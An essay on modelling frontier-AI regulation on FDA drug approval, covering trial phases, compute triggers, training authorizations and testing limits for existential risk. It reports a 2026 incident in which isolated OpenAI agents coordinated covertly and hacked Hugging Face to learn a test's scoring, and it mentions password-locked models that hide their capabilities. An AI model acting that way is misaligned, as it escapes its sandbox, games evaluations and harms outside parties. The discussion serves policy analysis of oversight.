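# Regulating AI on the model of drug approval, and the limits of the comparison for existential risk

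## How medicines are approved and why people propose the same for AI

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, has approved it. The company runs and pays for the tests, and the FDA reviews the results and decides whether to approve the medicine. Over the past decade, a growing number of people have proposed a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence. Most of them want developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time, to convince a regulator that a model is safe before the public can use it.

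Medicine is a natural comparison for frontier AI models because both drugs and models can do great good or great harm, outsiders cannot tell which by looking at them, and the people who know most about them profit from their sale. To judge the slogan "an FDA for AI", one needs to know what the FDA requires of drug companies.

### One drug from laboratory to pharmacy

A firm that develops a pill for high blood pressure first tests it on animals to learn what it damages and at what dose. Before testing it on people, the firm must obtain Investigational New Drug status for it, as is required for every drug under study in the United States. During the investigational stage that follows, the firm may test the pill on people under the FDA's supervision but may not sell it. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adds that the agency must also agree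 to the protocol, the firm's written plan for the tests.

Tests on people come in three phases. In Phase I the firm gives the pill to a small group of healthy volunteers and checks for basic toxicity. In Phase II it gives the pill to patients with high blood pressure and looks for signs that the pill lowers it, while still watching for harm. In Phase III it tests for both benefit and harm in a much larger group of patients, often thousands, and usually compares the pill with a placebo or an existing treatment. This group is large enough to distinguish the pill's effect from chance statistically.

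Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write in *An FDA for AI?* that the FDA sees a drug's trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the firm, though with less precision. A firm would also struggle to run a trial in secret, because hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians all take part in it. Reviewers also mostly know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have spent decades studying liver damage from drugs and have standard ways to measure it and estimate how likely it is. Although a drug could in theory go wrong in endless ways, Carpenter and Ezell write that the list is usually manageable in practice.

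Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail to win approval, though estimates vary with the disease and the years studied. That figure excludes the molecules that firms abandon after animal tests. Some candidates prove toxic, and many do not work well enough.

If our pill gets through its trials, the firm files a new drug application, a large dossier containing the trial results, data on how the firm will manufacture the pill, and a proposed label. The FDA uses this dossier to decide whether the firm may market the drug. The label states what the pill is for and what its dangers are, and its content has to come from the trials. Approval therefore lets the firm sell a particular product for a particular use, with particular warnings, and does not establish that the molecule is safe in general.

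The FDA continues to supervise a drug after it reaches pharmacies. It often orders further trials, called Phase IV trials. It also inspects factories, polices advertising, and gathers reports of "adverse events", the injuries and illnesses that turn up once many more people take the drug. Post-market surveillance means collecting reports of harm after release in order to change a product's terms of use or withdraw it. The agency can press for a new warning or take the drug off the market, which, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, makes the original approval reversible in practice.

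### How the law got there

Congress built this system in pieces, usually after people had been hurt. In the nineteenth century, almost anyone could sell almost anything as a cure. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, the physician Emilia Javorsky retells the story of Clark Stanley, a showman who sold a liniment that he said contained rattlesnake oil. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 gave the government its first power over such sellers, but only required them to label their products truthfully. Stanley had been selling his liniment for more than twenty years when federal chemists tested it in 1916 and found mostly mineral oil. He was fined $20.

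A law that only regulates labels can't stop the sale of a poison that is labelled truthfully or has never been tested. In 1937 an antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred Americans, many of them children, because the manufacturer had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent. Basic safety tests would have revealed the danger, but no law required them, and doctors prescribed the elixir in good faith. One mother whose child had died wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt and begged him to stop such sales.

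Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year, in 1938. It barred manufacturers from marketing a new drug without first sending the FDA an application that showed it to be safe. People who cite the FDA as a model for AI usually mean this requirement, because it moved the government's involvement from after the sale to before it.

The third law came in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the AI industry, describes the 1962 amendments as the point when the FDA became responsible for judging efficacy. Firms now had to prove through well-controlled studies that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The amendments also required firms to report adverse effects to the FDA, and anyone running a trial to explain the risks to participants and get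 their written consent.

Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and thinks frontier AI is still in Clark Stanley's era. Developers make large promises and release their products without a prior independent check.

### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, call the FDA's core method "approval regulation". Under this method, a regulator makes a firm run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step, wholly or in part. This definition makes it possible to say what would and would not count as an "FDA for AI". A gate is a point that a firm may not pass without permission. Our pill must pass one gate before the first human volunteer takes it and another before the first sale.

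Many rules cover either product testing or permission to enter the market, but not both. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it gave no official the power to stop a release based on those results. Many licensing schemes control who may enter a market but don't require any experiments on the product. Carpenter and Ezell insist on both because each is weak without the other.

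A regulator who can only ask for tests has little leverage over how well firms carry them out. If the regulator can also refuse approval, a sloppy trial can keep a firm's product off the market, so the firm follows the prescribed methods closely. Approval decisions benefit just as much from the tests, since without them the regulator would have to guess or take the firm's word. Together, the two powers also increase the amount of testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm would launch a pill once it felt 60 per cent sure that the pill was safe and effective, while the regulator will pass nothing below 95. Without the regulator, the firm would stop testing at 60, but to win approval it must keep running trials until it reaches 95 or gives up. Because of this extra testing, Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost of approval regulation to the experiments that come before the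 decision, and little to the decision itself. The benefit also comes from those experiments.

People who want to apply this model to AI argue first from the burden of proof. Ordinary law lets a company sell a product until somebody shows that it does harm, whereas approval regulation bars the sale until the company has shown that the product is acceptable. The two rules may well lead to the same result when evidence is plentiful, but when it is scarce, the first leaves the product on the market and the second keeps it off. Evidence about frontier models is scarce. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that nobody yet knew the exact risks of "foundation models", a broader term for general-purpose models on which others build applications, and that methods for modelling those risks were poor or absent. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that an AI company both builds the model and decides what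 counts as passing, while a drug company does not get the final say on whether its own trials suffice.

Another argument is that requiring evidence produces knowledge. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A firm that can sell without evidence has no reason to pay for studies, and some reason to avoid them, since the results might be bad. The FDA's demand for data created a field of expertise that doctors and researchers outside the companies could use. AI Now considers AI similarly opaque and hopes that a similar demand would produce the missing knowledge. It would also require evidence of benefits, arguing that regulators cannot weigh harms against benefits that developers merely assert.

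A drug company earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, partly because patents run out, so even a rich company depends on future approvals from the same agency. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this gives it a strong incentive to behave well all the time, because a good reputation with the regulator raises the chance of approval and shortens the wait. The reasoning should apply reasonably well to AI, since a frontier developer also depends on its newest model. Fines work less well on companies of this size. AI Now observes that large technology firms budget for fines every year, but cannot do the same for being kept out of a market. It concludes that a regulator has the most power, and a company the strongest motive to comply, just before market entry.

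Javorsky also argues that drug regulation made it easier for careful firms to compete. Before the FDA, a firm that paid for proper safety tests fell behind rivals that skipped them. Once the law required every firm to test, that disadvantage disappeared. She thinks frontier AI developers are now in the position drug firms were in before the FDA, each putting speed before safety because the others do.

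It is harder to say how far the FDA's record supports all this. Javorsky credits the agency's rules for American dominance in biotechnology, and notes that the United States held nearly 59 per cent of the sector's global value in 2021. That figure does not show how much of the lead is due to the FDA rather than to American research funding, patents or drug prices. But she also reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and she counts regulators' growing caution among the main causes.

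Javorsky concedes that the incentives can also work against better medicines. A firm that only has to meet a fixed standard will aim just to meet it, and a near-copy of an existing medicine (a "me-too" drug) does so at the lowest cost and risk.

### Who has asked for it, and in what words

The lawyer Andrew Tutt named the idea in his article "An FDA for Algorithms". In a passage that AI Now reprints, he argued that the complex drugs the FDA vets are "similar to black-box algorithms", and that the agency's past crises resemble those that dangerous algorithms could cause. He wanted lawmakers to learn from that history so that they would not repeat it. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later called for "FDA-style drug trials" for algorithms. They wanted some code to be scrutinized more closely than other code, much as the FDA regulates medicines more strictly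 than food supplements.

The proposal reached Congress in 2023. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and a persistent critic of the AI industry, recommended to the Senate "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" that would weigh risks against benefits before large-scale deployment. At the same hearing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a new regulator that would require a licence from developers whose work passed "a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke it. That December the Ada Lovelace Institute called for foundation models to require approval before they reach the market, with the burden of proof on developers. The institute drew more on how the FDA regulates the riskiest medical devices than on how it regulates drugs.

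In May 2026 the White House was considering an executive order on future models that might create security vulnerabilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He was concerned about cyberattacks on business and government networks. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test models before release, though he modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, but would later have to pass the tests to deploy a model in the United States. Marcus welcomed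 the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, argued on a podcast in October 2026 that AI should face a process like drug approval. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports him saying that a drug company has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that such a process "seems like the very least we should have for AI". In a Guardian interview relayed by Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he made a slightly different proposal, that companies should have to give an independent authority very good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm.

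Their proposals differ. Hassett spoke of proving that a model is safe, while Marcus and Hinton have both asked for benefits to be weighed against harms, a test that a risky model could pass if its benefits were large enough. Altman's licence would apply to the developer's effort, while the Ada Lovelace Institute's approval gate would apply to the finished model. Not everyone who studies the FDA for lessons advocates this approach. AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency and calls the "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of FDA approval would suit frontier models. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson reject the idea outright, arguing that it would lead to technological stagnation.

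The American public seems to favour checks on AI before release. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80 per cent supported federal authority to block a risky system. These measures come close to the testing and veto used in drug approval, but a power to block risky systems may still require the government to show the risk, whereas the FDA can refuse a drug because the firm has provided too little evidence. A January 2022 poll found only 52 per cent support for a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. Differences in wording could explain the gap as easily as a change of mind. The newest survey, which Labow (2026) presents for the polling centre AP-NORC in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that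 eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but people who share that goal may disagree about approval.

### The harm that may not fit

Some advocates want approval because they fear existential harm, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, including irreversible loss of control to AI. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* notes that Hinton has put the chance of extinction from AI within a few decades at 10 to 20 per cent, which he acknowledges is a personal estimate. The comparison with medicines might fail for this kind of harm. If AI takes over, Hinton told The Guardian in remarks that Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes, "you don't get a second chance". A drug trial exposes a limited number of people, so a bad result injures some of them and everyone else can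 be warned. Such injuries are also common enough to measure statistically. An existential catastrophe could happen at most once, so its frequency can't be measured, and a test that set one off would itself be the disaster. A new warning label or a withdrawal from the market would come too late. Even the law of 1938 was possible only because the country had survived Elixir Sulfanilamide and could legislate afterwards.

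## What would need permission, and at what moment

The FDA approves an easily identified product, one molecule at a stated strength for a stated use. If the maker of a blood-pressure pill also wants to sell it for heart failure, it has to run new trials and apply again. If it changes the molecule, it has a new drug. Carpenter and Ezell list an identifiable product as one of the conditions that make approval regulation workable, and the difficulty of defining one as a reason it may suit frontier AI badly. They also note that the law helped make medical products identifiable by creating categories such as the Investigational New Drug and the Class III device. A law on AI could create categories too, but its drafters would have to decide what counts as a new model.

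### One model in four forms

Suppose a developer trains a model called M. In the first stage, pretraining, M learns from a large share of the useful text on the internet. This stage uses most of the computing and produces a base model, in practice a file of numbers called weights that determine how M behaves. The developer then fine-tunes M, training it further on narrower material until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Next, engineers connect the assistant to a web browser and to software that calls on it repeatedly until a task is done. M is now an agent, although its weights have not changed. Finally, the developer publishes the weights, and anybody with suitable computers can copy M and train it further.

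A rule about sales would not cover a base model that the developer never sells in that form. The model's weights still need guarding, because a thief who copies them has the same model that the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Theft is one of the main concerns in Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models.

It is harder to decide when fine-tuning should need permission. If every fine-tuned version counted as a new product, the regulator would receive too many applications, most of them trivial. If none did, a developer could win approval for a well-behaved M and then train the good behaviour away, which researchers have shown to be cheap. Salvador proposes a middle course. While M is under review, a developer who fine-tunes it must repeat a large, representative sample of the tests already done. After release, a developer who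 wants to fine-tune M to fix a safety problem tells the regulator first, and M stays in use while they repeat as many tests as the change seems to merit. The Ada Lovelace Institute borrows a similar idea from the FDA's treatment of medical software. Makers describe in advance the changes they expect to make, and a significant change in what the model can do could trigger further checks. Both schemes depend on somebody judging how significant a change is, often before anyone has tested it. The institute warns that aircraft makers have under-reported changes to avoid costs such as retraining pilots.

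Salvador would regulate the model rather than the systems that people build around it. Turning M into an agent changes nothing inside the model, so the new tools would not by themselves require a new application, even though they can make M much more capable. When researchers found that prompting models to reason step by step improved their answers, every sufficiently capable model got better at once, including models already on the market. A new paper cannot increase the strength of pills that people already have at home. Salvador therefore wants developers to test M with the best tools available and to repeat the tests after release as the tools improve.

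Publishing the weights calls for a separate decision. The developer can monitor what people do with the model on its own website, but it can't stop somebody who has downloaded the model from removing the safeguards. Salvador would set different requirements for each "deployment environment", such as a public website, open release, military use or use inside the company. If outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model, the tests would have to include fine-tuning by a hostile user. The approval would list the settings in which the developer may use the model, and every other use would be illegal. This would be stricter than drug law, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses that the FDA never reviewed.

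The regulator also has to know that the model in use is the one it approved. A chemist can check what is in a pill, but a developer could submit one model and run another, or use a "password-locked" model, which imitates a weaker one until someone enters a password. The FDA requires a unique identifier on each approved medical device, and researchers have proposed the same for AI models, but Salvador doubts that identifiers would stop a dishonest firm. He is more hopeful about hardware methods for checking which data and how much computing went into a model.

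### Compute, revenue or capability

Most AI models are harmless enough that nobody wants a regulator to examine them, so an approval law also needs a trigger that determines which models it covers. The most common proposal is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order required reporting above 10^26 operations, and Salvador uses the same figure for approval. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, which brings extra duties but no approval requirement. Compute roughly tracks risk and is easy to measure. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, so it is the only one of the usual triggers that works well for approval before training.

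A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly, however. According to research that Salvador cites, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. The computing that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Together these make a given level of capability about four times cheaper each year. In 2024, it cost more than $150 million to train a model with the abilities that 10^26 operations then implied. One forecast puts the cost of matching those abilities at $1 million by 2028 and under $100,000 before 2030. The same trend was visible by late 2023, when a model with 7 billion weights outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion, on a standard test.

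A regulator would then have reason to lower the compute threshold, to keep covering dangerous models as they get cheaper to train, but that would also bring in anyone with a few good chips. Raising it would keep the number of applications manageable but exempt some capable models. Salvador counts this among the serious unsolved problems of his plan. He suggests tiers, with only a report required at the lowest and full approval at the highest, and would let the regulator call in a smaller model if its design is new. Neither measure helps much if a model trained for $100,000 can do something catastrophic. A compute threshold also counts only training, so it misses capabilities a model gains later from better tools.

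A revenue trigger spares small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires transparency rather than approval, reserves its heavier duties for developers that pass 10^26 operations and take in more than $500 million a year. A revenue trigger makes sense if the concern is the cost of compliance, or if harm grows with the number of customers, but it makes less sense for existential harm, because a company can train a powerful model on investors' money before it has sold anything. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars within about a year with no product on the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests sorting models partly by how many people and applications use them, which has a similar weakness, because a model could escape during testing, before it has any users.

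Measured capability is the trigger closest to what people fear. A rule might require approval once a model can give somebody real help in making a biological weapon, however little the model cost to train. But nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, so a capability trigger can stop a release but has to rest on a forecast before training. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy tried to deal with this through a "safety buffer", a margin that starts the precautions for a dangerous ability before the model has it. Tests can also miss an ability that the testers didn't know how to bring out. The best arrangement is probably to use compute to determine who must talk to the regulator before training, and measured capability to determine what happens afterwards.

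### The base model or the application

A company needs the FDA's permission to market a drug. The AI Now Institute notes that an American law on AI might work better if it regulated sales instead, since rules about what companies may say in their marketing could conflict with the First Amendment. It would still be unclear what counts as entering the market when one company makes the base model, another builds a recruitment tool on it, and an employer buys the tool to use on job applicants.

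In a memo on its discussions with experts on the FDA and AI, the AI Now Institute concluded that FDA-style methods apply best to finished applications, where a regulator can check, for example, whether a recruitment tool picks good candidates and whether it discriminates. For base models, the institute saw "potentially intractable challenges", above all the need to identify in advance every harm that a general-purpose model might cause. It suggested that financial regulators' handling of systemic risk could be a better guide, and asked that developers at least document their base models and the data behind them.

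The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to need approval for a base model just before they make it widely available, and wants a second approval for applications in high-risk fields. It compares this to the way the FDA treats ordinary commercial software inside a medical device. An energy company that wanted to run part of the grid with an approved model would still need the energy regulator's permission, but would get it more easily. The institute's main argument is that a fault in a base model spreads to everything built on it. A company that builds on the model may be unable to find the fault, and the harm may have spread by the time it tries.

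Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different harms in mind. Whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends on who uses it and for what, so the AI Now Institute is right that a general test of the base model will not settle the question. Existential harm depends far less on the application. A model that can help design a pandemic virus or resist being switched off is dangerous whatever its customers use it for. Approval for each application would also come too late if the model caused harm before anyone had built an application with it. That is a good reason to require approval at the base model for extreme risks, but it doesn't make the harms any easier to list in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that tests and standards for base models are immature, and would start with light requirements and tighten them as the regulator learns, which assumes that the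 early mistakes will be survivable.

### Thalidomide before approval

Thalidomide showed Americans the weakness of regulating drugs at the point of sale, which had once seemed natural because an unapproved drug in a warehouse harms nobody. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Meanwhile, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the firm withdrew its application in March 1962. The FDA first approved thalidomide in 1998, for a complication of leprosy.

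American women took thalidomide in the early 1960s even though the FDA had not approved it. The law of 1938 let a firm send an unapproved drug to doctors for research without the agency's permission. Richardson-Merrell sent about 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. The firm's salesmen recruited many of the doctors and assured them that they need not report any results. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental. Many doctors kept no proper records, so the FDA later struggled to trace the tablets. Salvador counts 17 affected births in the United States. Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug kept that number far below the thousands born abroad, but it did not stop the firm from handing out tablets as research.

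The 1962 amendments and the FDA's 1963 rules closed this route. Before testing a drug on people, a firm now had to give the agency its animal results, its trial plan, and the names and qualifications of the doctors, and the agency could stop the trial. Today the FDA has up to thirty days to review the plan. In effect, the United States moved its first permission requirement from the first sale to the first human exposure.

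### The break-in at Hugging Face

Exposure to an AI model begins when the model can act on anything outside its own computers, which may be long before it has a customer. Models use software tools to carry out tasks during some kinds of training and in many tests. The clearest public example of harm at this stage came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

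METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

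The attack was far from an existential catastrophe, and METR's reading of the motive does not suggest an attempt to gain lasting control. But it shows that a test can injure people who never agreed to take part. A requirement for approval before sale would not have covered the test. Approval regulation could even increase this danger, because its main effect is to make firms test more. In a drug trial, the doctors at least know who has taken the drug and can watch those people for side effects. Here the developer learned that its test had gone wrong only a week after the attack ended, much like the doctors who could not say where their thalidomide had gone.

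Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The company made that decision itself, whereas the FDA can impose a "clinical hold" when a drug trial goes wrong, whether or not the firm agrees.

### Moving the gate earlier

Several proposals would let a regulator refuse permission for AI activities. Carpenter and Ezell mention plans to license the development of models, their deployment, or the running of large data centres. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, wants the government to "track and license large concentrations of AI chips", as quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute. He also wants it to make cloud companies check who is renting enough chips to train an advanced model. The institute itself proposes that developers notify the regulator before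 a large training run and share information about it. Notification would give officials time to prepare but would not let them refuse the run.

Salvador's plan is the most detailed. He models it on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and proposes a Federal AI Administration to run it. A developer would pass through five phases.

In the first stage, called Ideation, the developer talks informally with the regulator about the model it has in mind and reports how much compute it expects to use. If that amount is below the threshold, the developer usually needs nothing further from this process.

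Above the threshold, the developer must apply for permission to train. Its application describes the model's design, its training data, the training timetable and where the finished model will be used. It also names the data centres, which need a certificate showing what class of attacker they can keep out, and sets out the safety precautions for the training run and early tests. Most unusually, the developer must predict, within a stated range, the results of tests it will run on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at fixed points in training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the reasoning and grants or refuses a Training Authorization.

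During training, inspectors compare the checkpoints with the forecasts. If the model does much better than predicted, the developer must revise its forecasts and may have to tighten its security. If a model were already among the best in the world a third of the way through training, and still improving fast, the board could halt the run. Developers therefore have a reason to forecast honestly, because a forecast that is too high makes them pay for unnecessary precautions and one that is too low risks a pause. Meanwhile, the developer and the regulator agree on a list of requirements for the finished model and a plan for testing each one. The fourth phase begins when the regulator has accepted both documents and the final model.

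The developer now runs the tests and uses the results to argue that the model meets every requirement. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without saying in advance which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for permission to use it in a narrower setting. At the end, the regulator issues a card that states where and how the developer may deploy the model, along with instructions for keeping it safe. In the fifth phase, the regulator continues to inspect and test the model while it is in use.

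Drug law has no equivalent to requiring permission before training, since the FDA does not license chemists to make a molecule. This requirement also rests on the proposal's weakest science. Scaling laws predict fairly well how a model's overall error will fall as compute grows, but Salvador admits that they may not reveal a new ability before it appears. His checkpoints are meant to make up for that. They would probably catch an ability that developed gradually, but they would miss one that appeared suddenly between two checkpoints in a model able to hide it.

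He defends the training gate mostly as a protection against theft, so he suggests that a first version of the law might require approval only before release and add the training gate once models become more tempting to steal. Someone whose main fear is loss of control would want the training gate first. The July break-in also suggests that the test environment needs more attention than his plan gives it. He says that dangerous experiments belong in a "sandbox", a sealed computer environment, but the developer would not need separate approval for each experiment. The simplest fix would be to have the Training Authorization cover the sandbox too, and to have inspectors try to break out of it before the model is run there.

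### Permission to use a model inside the company

A developer can start using a model internally as soon as training ends. Engineers may use it to write code or help build the next model, and both tasks can give it wide access to the company's computers. This could pose a greater existential risk than offering the model on a public website, where the developer filters what customers ask and sees what they do.

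Current law hardly covers developers' internal use of their own models. The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. California requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't need its permission. Salvador would require permission, because he treats internal use as another deployment environment with its own requirements. For instance, a model that only trusted employees can use might need fewer tests for bias.

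Salvador considers covert internal use one of the hardest problems for the scheme. A firm could let the regulator supervise the training run, then secretly give its engineers a copy of the finished model during the months of official review. Drug companies have little to gain from this kind of cheating because, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, a medicine has to pass through licensed doctors and insurers before it earns much money, and they notice when a product has no approval. An AI company can profit from using its own model, and the temptation grows with the model's value. Salvador relies mainly on employees to report covert use, and would offer them legal protection and cash rewards. He recalls that Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came out in 2015 after an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators that the cars contained "defeat devices". Rewards might work at a large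 company where hundreds of engineers use the model, but less well where only a dozen loyal engineers do.

### Cost, secrecy and the burden on research

Early approval gates are burdensome, and critics worry most about delay. Salvador estimates that no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than about a year, so a few extra months could make a company lose its position, or the United States lose its lead over China. He cites nuclear power as an industry that approval rules have slowed, though he doubts that they explain its whole decline. He replies that developers can do most of the paperwork while the model trains, which takes several months anyway, and can submit results one by one instead of waiting for the complete file. He also argues that a lead is worth little if a foreign government can steal the model. He still counts the effect on American leadership among the serious problems.

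He is less worried about small companies because he expects the threshold to exempt most of them and thinks the government could subsidise the rest. This reply is hard to reconcile with his own figures on compute. If the cost of reaching the threshold falls below $100,000, the rules will cover many small companies unless the regulator raises the threshold. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests less restrictive rules for companies with few users. That would ease their burden, but the number of users is a poor guide to the danger of existential harm.

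Developers also worry about secrecy, because an application to train would contain the model's design and a description of its data, which are among the company's most valuable secrets, and government offices leak. Salvador answers that aircraft makers give the FAA comparable secrets, that the FAA may withhold them from freedom of information requests, and that thieves do not regularly obtain aircraft designs. The comparison understates the risk for AI, because someone who steals an aircraft design must still build the aircraft, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. Inspectors could reduce the risk by examining the model on the developer's own machines.

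Researchers object, as drug firms seldom do, that a gate before training would make them ask permission to do research even if they never intend to sell anything. It could also slow safety research, since some dangerous behaviour may only appear in the most capable models. A threshold of 10^26 operations would affect very few academics, because a single run of that size costs more than most universities can pay. For those who want to study a frontier model without training one, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that developers first release it to a small number of vetted researchers. That would help outsiders, but a company's own scientists would still have to wait before each large experiment. Whether the wait is justified depends on how likely one thinks the experiment itself is to do great harm.

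### Dangerous pathogens as a closer comparison

Biologists who work with dangerous pathogens already need this kind of permission. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox and died. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, although investigators never proved beyond dispute how it had reached her. A requirement for approval before sale would not have applied, because no company was selling anything. Today only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the smallpox virus, and a World Health Organization committee reviews experiments with the live virus before they begin.

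American law applies a milder version to a longer list of organisms and toxins. A laboratory must register before holding them, the government checks the background of everyone with access, and certain experiments need approval in advance. These rules correspond closely to the early gates proposed for AI. Registering a laboratory resembles certifying a data centre, and approving an experiment resembles authorising a training run. Biologists also grade laboratories by what they can safely contain, much as Salvador would grade data centres by the attackers they can resist.

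The list is less useful when an experiment creates something new. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After years of argument, the American government adopted a rule in 2017 that required a panel to review such projects before a federal health agency funded them. The panel had to judge an organism that did not yet exist, as a regulator would have to judge an untrained model. The rule did not cover privately funded work. Private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI, so a rule attached to public grants would miss almost all of it.

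Refusing permission also sacrifices much less in biology than in AI. A government that blocks a flu experiment gives up some knowledge, and perhaps a better vaccine. One that blocks a frontier training run may give up products worth billions of dollars, along with whatever medical or scientific advances the model would have brought. A mistaken refusal would therefore be a greater loss in AI, and the regulator would face more pressure to approve.

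But a virus is easier to contain than an AI agent. A virus escapes through a torn glove or a faulty air duct, and engineers can list and seal most of these routes. The agents in OpenAI's test, by contrast, could share what they learned and try again.

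## What evidence an applicant could offer

At whatever stage the law requires approval, the regulator has to predict from the applicant's evidence what the product will do. Drug reviewers can do this fairly well because trials are suited to the question. Most of the features that make trials work are missing for a model that might cause existential harm, so developers have had to look for other kinds of evidence.

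### What a clean trial proves

Reviewers of a blood-pressure pill know most of the injuries to look for, and patients are similar enough that a few thousand can represent the millions who may take the pill later. One patient's liver failure also doesn't cause another's, so each patient counts as separate evidence.

These conditions let statisticians calculate how much risk a clean result rules out. Suppose none of the n patients in a trial suffers liver failure. If each patient runs a risk p, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5 per cent when p equals 3/n. A higher risk would produce a clean trial less than one time in twenty, so statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that the true risk is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A clean trial of 3,000 patients excludes a risk above 1 in 1,000. To exclude a risk of 1 in a million, the firm would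 need 3 million patients, far more than an ordinary drug trial enrols.

Even a good trial can miss rare injuries. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a three in four chance of producing no cases. If ten million people then took the drug, about a thousand would suffer liver failure. Drug regulators accept this risk because doctors report the first cases and the agency can withdraw the drug.

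### Failures too rare to test for

The same arithmetic applies to aviation software. Authorities want catastrophic failures of a flight-control system to occur less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the software for three billion hours without a failure to show that it meets this standard. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 of them.

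Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered whether engineers could avoid it by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, so that a disaster would require most of the versions to fail together. If the failures were independent, engineers could multiply several modest probabilities to get a tiny one. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 separately written versions of one program in 1986 and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish independence at the required level without the impossible amount of testing that the method was meant to avoid.

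The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it about even odds of surviving another 1,000. An observer who believes after those 1,000 hours that the program will probably run for a billion must have been nearly convinced of it before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini considered mathematical proofs, good engineering practice and the record of similar programs, but found that none gave strong enough grounds for such confidence.

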